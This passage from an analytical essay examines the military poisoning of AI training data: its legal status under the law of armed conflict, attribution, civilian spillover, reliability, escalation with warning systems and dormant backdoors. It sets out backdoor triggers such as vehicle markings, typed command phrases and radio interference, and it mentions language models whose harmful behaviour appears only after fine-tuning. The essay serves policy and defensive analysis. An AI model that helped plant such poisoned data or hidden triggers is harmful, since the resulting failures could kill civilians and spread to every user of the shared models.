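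China may also have made its own AI systems easier to poison. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Some asked for software that would gather news, social media and business data to predict unrest and political tension. The requests don't show whether anyone built a working system. If someone did, an outsider could try to mislead it just by publishing false news or social media posts.

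### Is data an "object", and is corrupting it an "attack"?

Because the poisoning would happen in peacetime, Conti treats the law of armed conflict as guidance rather than binding law. Planners would choose only models with military uses, limit the expected harm to civilians and show a concrete military advantage. Other international law, such as the rules on sovereignty, still applies in peacetime. Gary Corn and Eric Jensen examined poisoning under general international law in 2024, but the subject remains niche. According to Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), the abstracts for a regional conference on AI and the law of war were all about data, but none mentioned data poisoning.

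Once a war has begun, the law of armed conflict applies, but lawyers disagree about how it covers data. The UN's disarmament research institute reports that after more than a decade of international talks, interpretations still differ on what counts as an "attack" and whether data is an "object" (UNIDIR, 2026).

The second question matters because armies may not attack civilian objects. The 2013 Tallinn Manual, in which experts applied existing law to cyber warfare, held that data is intangible and so can't be an object. In *Military Objectives 2.0* (2015), Mačák argued that data does qualify because people can alter and destroy it. On the Tallinn view, the ban on attacking civilian objects would not stop a state from wiping a civilian picture archive if this caused no physical damage or injury. On Mačák's view the ban would apply, but civilian objects lose this protection when they make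 an effective contribution to military action. An archive that an army uses to train its detectors might therefore become a lawful target.

Poisoning does not fit either view well. An attacker who adds a thousand mislabelled pictures to a public collection leaves every existing picture intact, so it is hard to say which object the attacker has damaged.

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". The proportionality rule, which forbids excessive civilian harm, applies only to attacks. On a narrow reading, an operation is an attack only if its planners can expect it to cause death, injury or physical damage. The International Committee of the Red Cross also counts disabling a computer as an attack. UNIDIR examines a scenario between these positions, in which a cyber operation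 deletes data and stops a system from working without physically damaging it. A backdoored detector is even harder to classify, because it keeps working until the trigger appears.

The intended error may matter more than the method. Poisoning a model to overlook tanks hurts nobody directly, but poisoning it to send missiles into the wrong buildings makes deaths foreseeable and would probably be an attack even on the narrow reading. A backdoor that makes soldiers look like civilians to the model raises a separate problem, because the law allows camouflage and decoys but forbids feigning civilian status in order to kill.

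### Who answers for a poisoned strike

If a drone misled by poisoned data hits a school, one army launched it and another state caused the error. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik examines which of the two should bear an attacker's legal duties and proposes a model based on foreseeable harm. Under such a model, a soldier whose patterned glasses only hide him from a drone would have few of these duties. If he could foresee that the pattern would steer the drone into the house next door, his duties might be as extensive as those of the people who launched it. They would still have to check the target, and do so more carefully if they had any reason to suspect poisoning.

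The delay between planting a backdoor and its effects makes it harder to judge which harms are foreseeable. An agent who plants a backdoor in 2026 can't know which armies will have copied the model by 2031 or what they will aim it at.

### Civilian and allied models

In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) warn that the spread of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy, which could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. They note that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. It is hard to poison the data of an opponent that relies on commercial models without also affecting ordinary customers, who use the same models and much of the same data.

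How far the damage spreads depends largely on how the poisoned data gets in. An agent who relabels pictures inside a military laboratory mainly affects that laboratory's models. Poisoned public data, such as the Pravda network's pages in Common Crawl, reaches everyone who trains on it. A poisoned private dataset can also do harm elsewhere if its owner publishes weights trained on it or sells a detector built with it abroad.

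Conti's answer is to choose targets carefully and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. This may not be easy, because the poisoned detectors in the TNO experiment on military vehicles often misread vehicles that carried no patch. If poisoning raises the share of civilian trucks that a detector reports as military from 1 to 3 percent, and 1,000 such trucks pass each day, it will misreport 20 more a day. Conti concedes that poisoning could erode trust in AI worldwide, but thinks protecting American troops justifies it.

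### Uncertain effects

The attacker can't be sure that the poison will work when it is needed. The developers may discard the data, switch to another base model or retire the system. If each retraining has a 20 percent chance of removing a backdoor, the chance that it survives eight retrainings is about 17 percent. The attacker could check only by showing the trigger to the enemy's system and watching what it does, which might reveal the backdoor.

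Conti replies that poisoning need not be reliable. He presents it as controlled degradation of an enemy's decisions, preferably combined with camouflage and decoys. That is a reasonable aim for a long campaign, but making the enemy's software somewhat more likely to err gives little assurance to a pilot about to cross an air-defence line.

### False blame and slow attribution

Conti considers it an advantage that poisoning by a human agent is nearly impossible to trace. Hershkovitz agrees that attribution is difficult, since the failures look like ordinary drift and states can work through contractors or criminals. Investigators do sometimes identify those behind cyberattacks, as in 2020, when the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included NotPetya, destructive malware released in 2017. But unlike NotPetya's victims, who knew at once that they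 had been attacked, the owner of a poisoned model may not realize it.

Because poisoning is hard to attribute, it is also easy to blame the innocent. In October 2026 China Military Online's *Beware of "data poisoning" by Japanese right-wing forces* (2026) accused Japanese nationalists of feeding falsified Second World War history into leading language models. It described an organised operation with money from Japan's foreign ministry, but cited only "recent media reports" and "multiple sources". Any government would struggle to disprove such a charge, especially one with a known poisoning programme.

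Conti warns that if a corrupted system kills civilians, its owner may blame the United States, especially after finding signs of interference. He recommends careful targeting, ethical oversight and information campaigns prepared in advance. But it is awkward to prepare a public defence of an operation that the government never intends to acknowledge.

### Warning systems and escalation

An error in a model that warns of attack could do far more harm than one in a single drone. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported American missile launches because of sunlight reflected off clouds, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. But IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that failures in software that advises commanders can cause unintended escalation even when a person is formally in control. Countries outside the war can also become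 involved, as when a NATO jet shot down a diverted Ukrainian drone over Estonia.

Discovering the poisoning could be as dangerous as suffering its effects. A government that finds a backdoor in its warning software can't tell whether the intruder wanted to hide a few aircraft or prepare a first strike. During a crisis, it may assume a first strike.

Probasco and colleagues argue that if China comes to rely on AI to interpret world events from open sources, the United States will need new ways to send credible military and diplomatic signals. Filling those sources with falsehoods would make such signals harder to send. If Washington withdrew a carrier to show restraint, for instance, Chinese analysts would have reason to treat the reports as more planted falsehoods.

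Conti argues that covert poisoning avoids overt escalation, and he would limit it to systems tied to military objectives. That limit would still allow attacks on warning systems, because they are military. An explicit ban on targeting nuclear and early-warning systems would answer the objection better, but he doesn't propose one.

### Poison placed before a crisis

Hershkovitz describes dormant poisoning as a way to prepare a battlefield years in advance. The trigger could be a marking on vehicles, a phrase typed into a command system or a kind of radio interference that occurs only in war. Peacetime tests would not include any of these triggers. He also cites research on language models whose harmful behaviour appears only after a user fine-tunes them.

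He argues that this weakens deterrence, because a defender can't threaten to punish an intrusion it hasn't found. A backdoor is also of little use to the attacker as a deterrent, because threatening to use it would send the other side looking for it.

A defender can make a hidden backdoor less likely but can't rule it out. If 10 percent of the available models contain one, and a scan catches 70 percent of those while wrongly flagging 5 percent of clean models, a model that passes the scan still has about a 3 percent chance of containing a backdoor.

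A treaty against data poisoning would be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a poisoned dataset looks like any other, and a state that has planted nothing has no way to prove it. Letting a rival's inspectors examine a model's weights and training data would also give the rival what it needs to compute a disguise that fools the model.

Hershkovitz concludes that defenders should assume some of their systems are already compromised and plan to keep working anyway. Such planning also reduces what an attacker can gain. Conti wants doubt to slow an enemy, but he admits that the United States is particularly vulnerable because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. Whether a contest in poisoning would favour the United States depends partly on which side could better manage without its models. According to Defense One, the Chinese military is already training commanders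 to recognise and overrule bad advice from its models.
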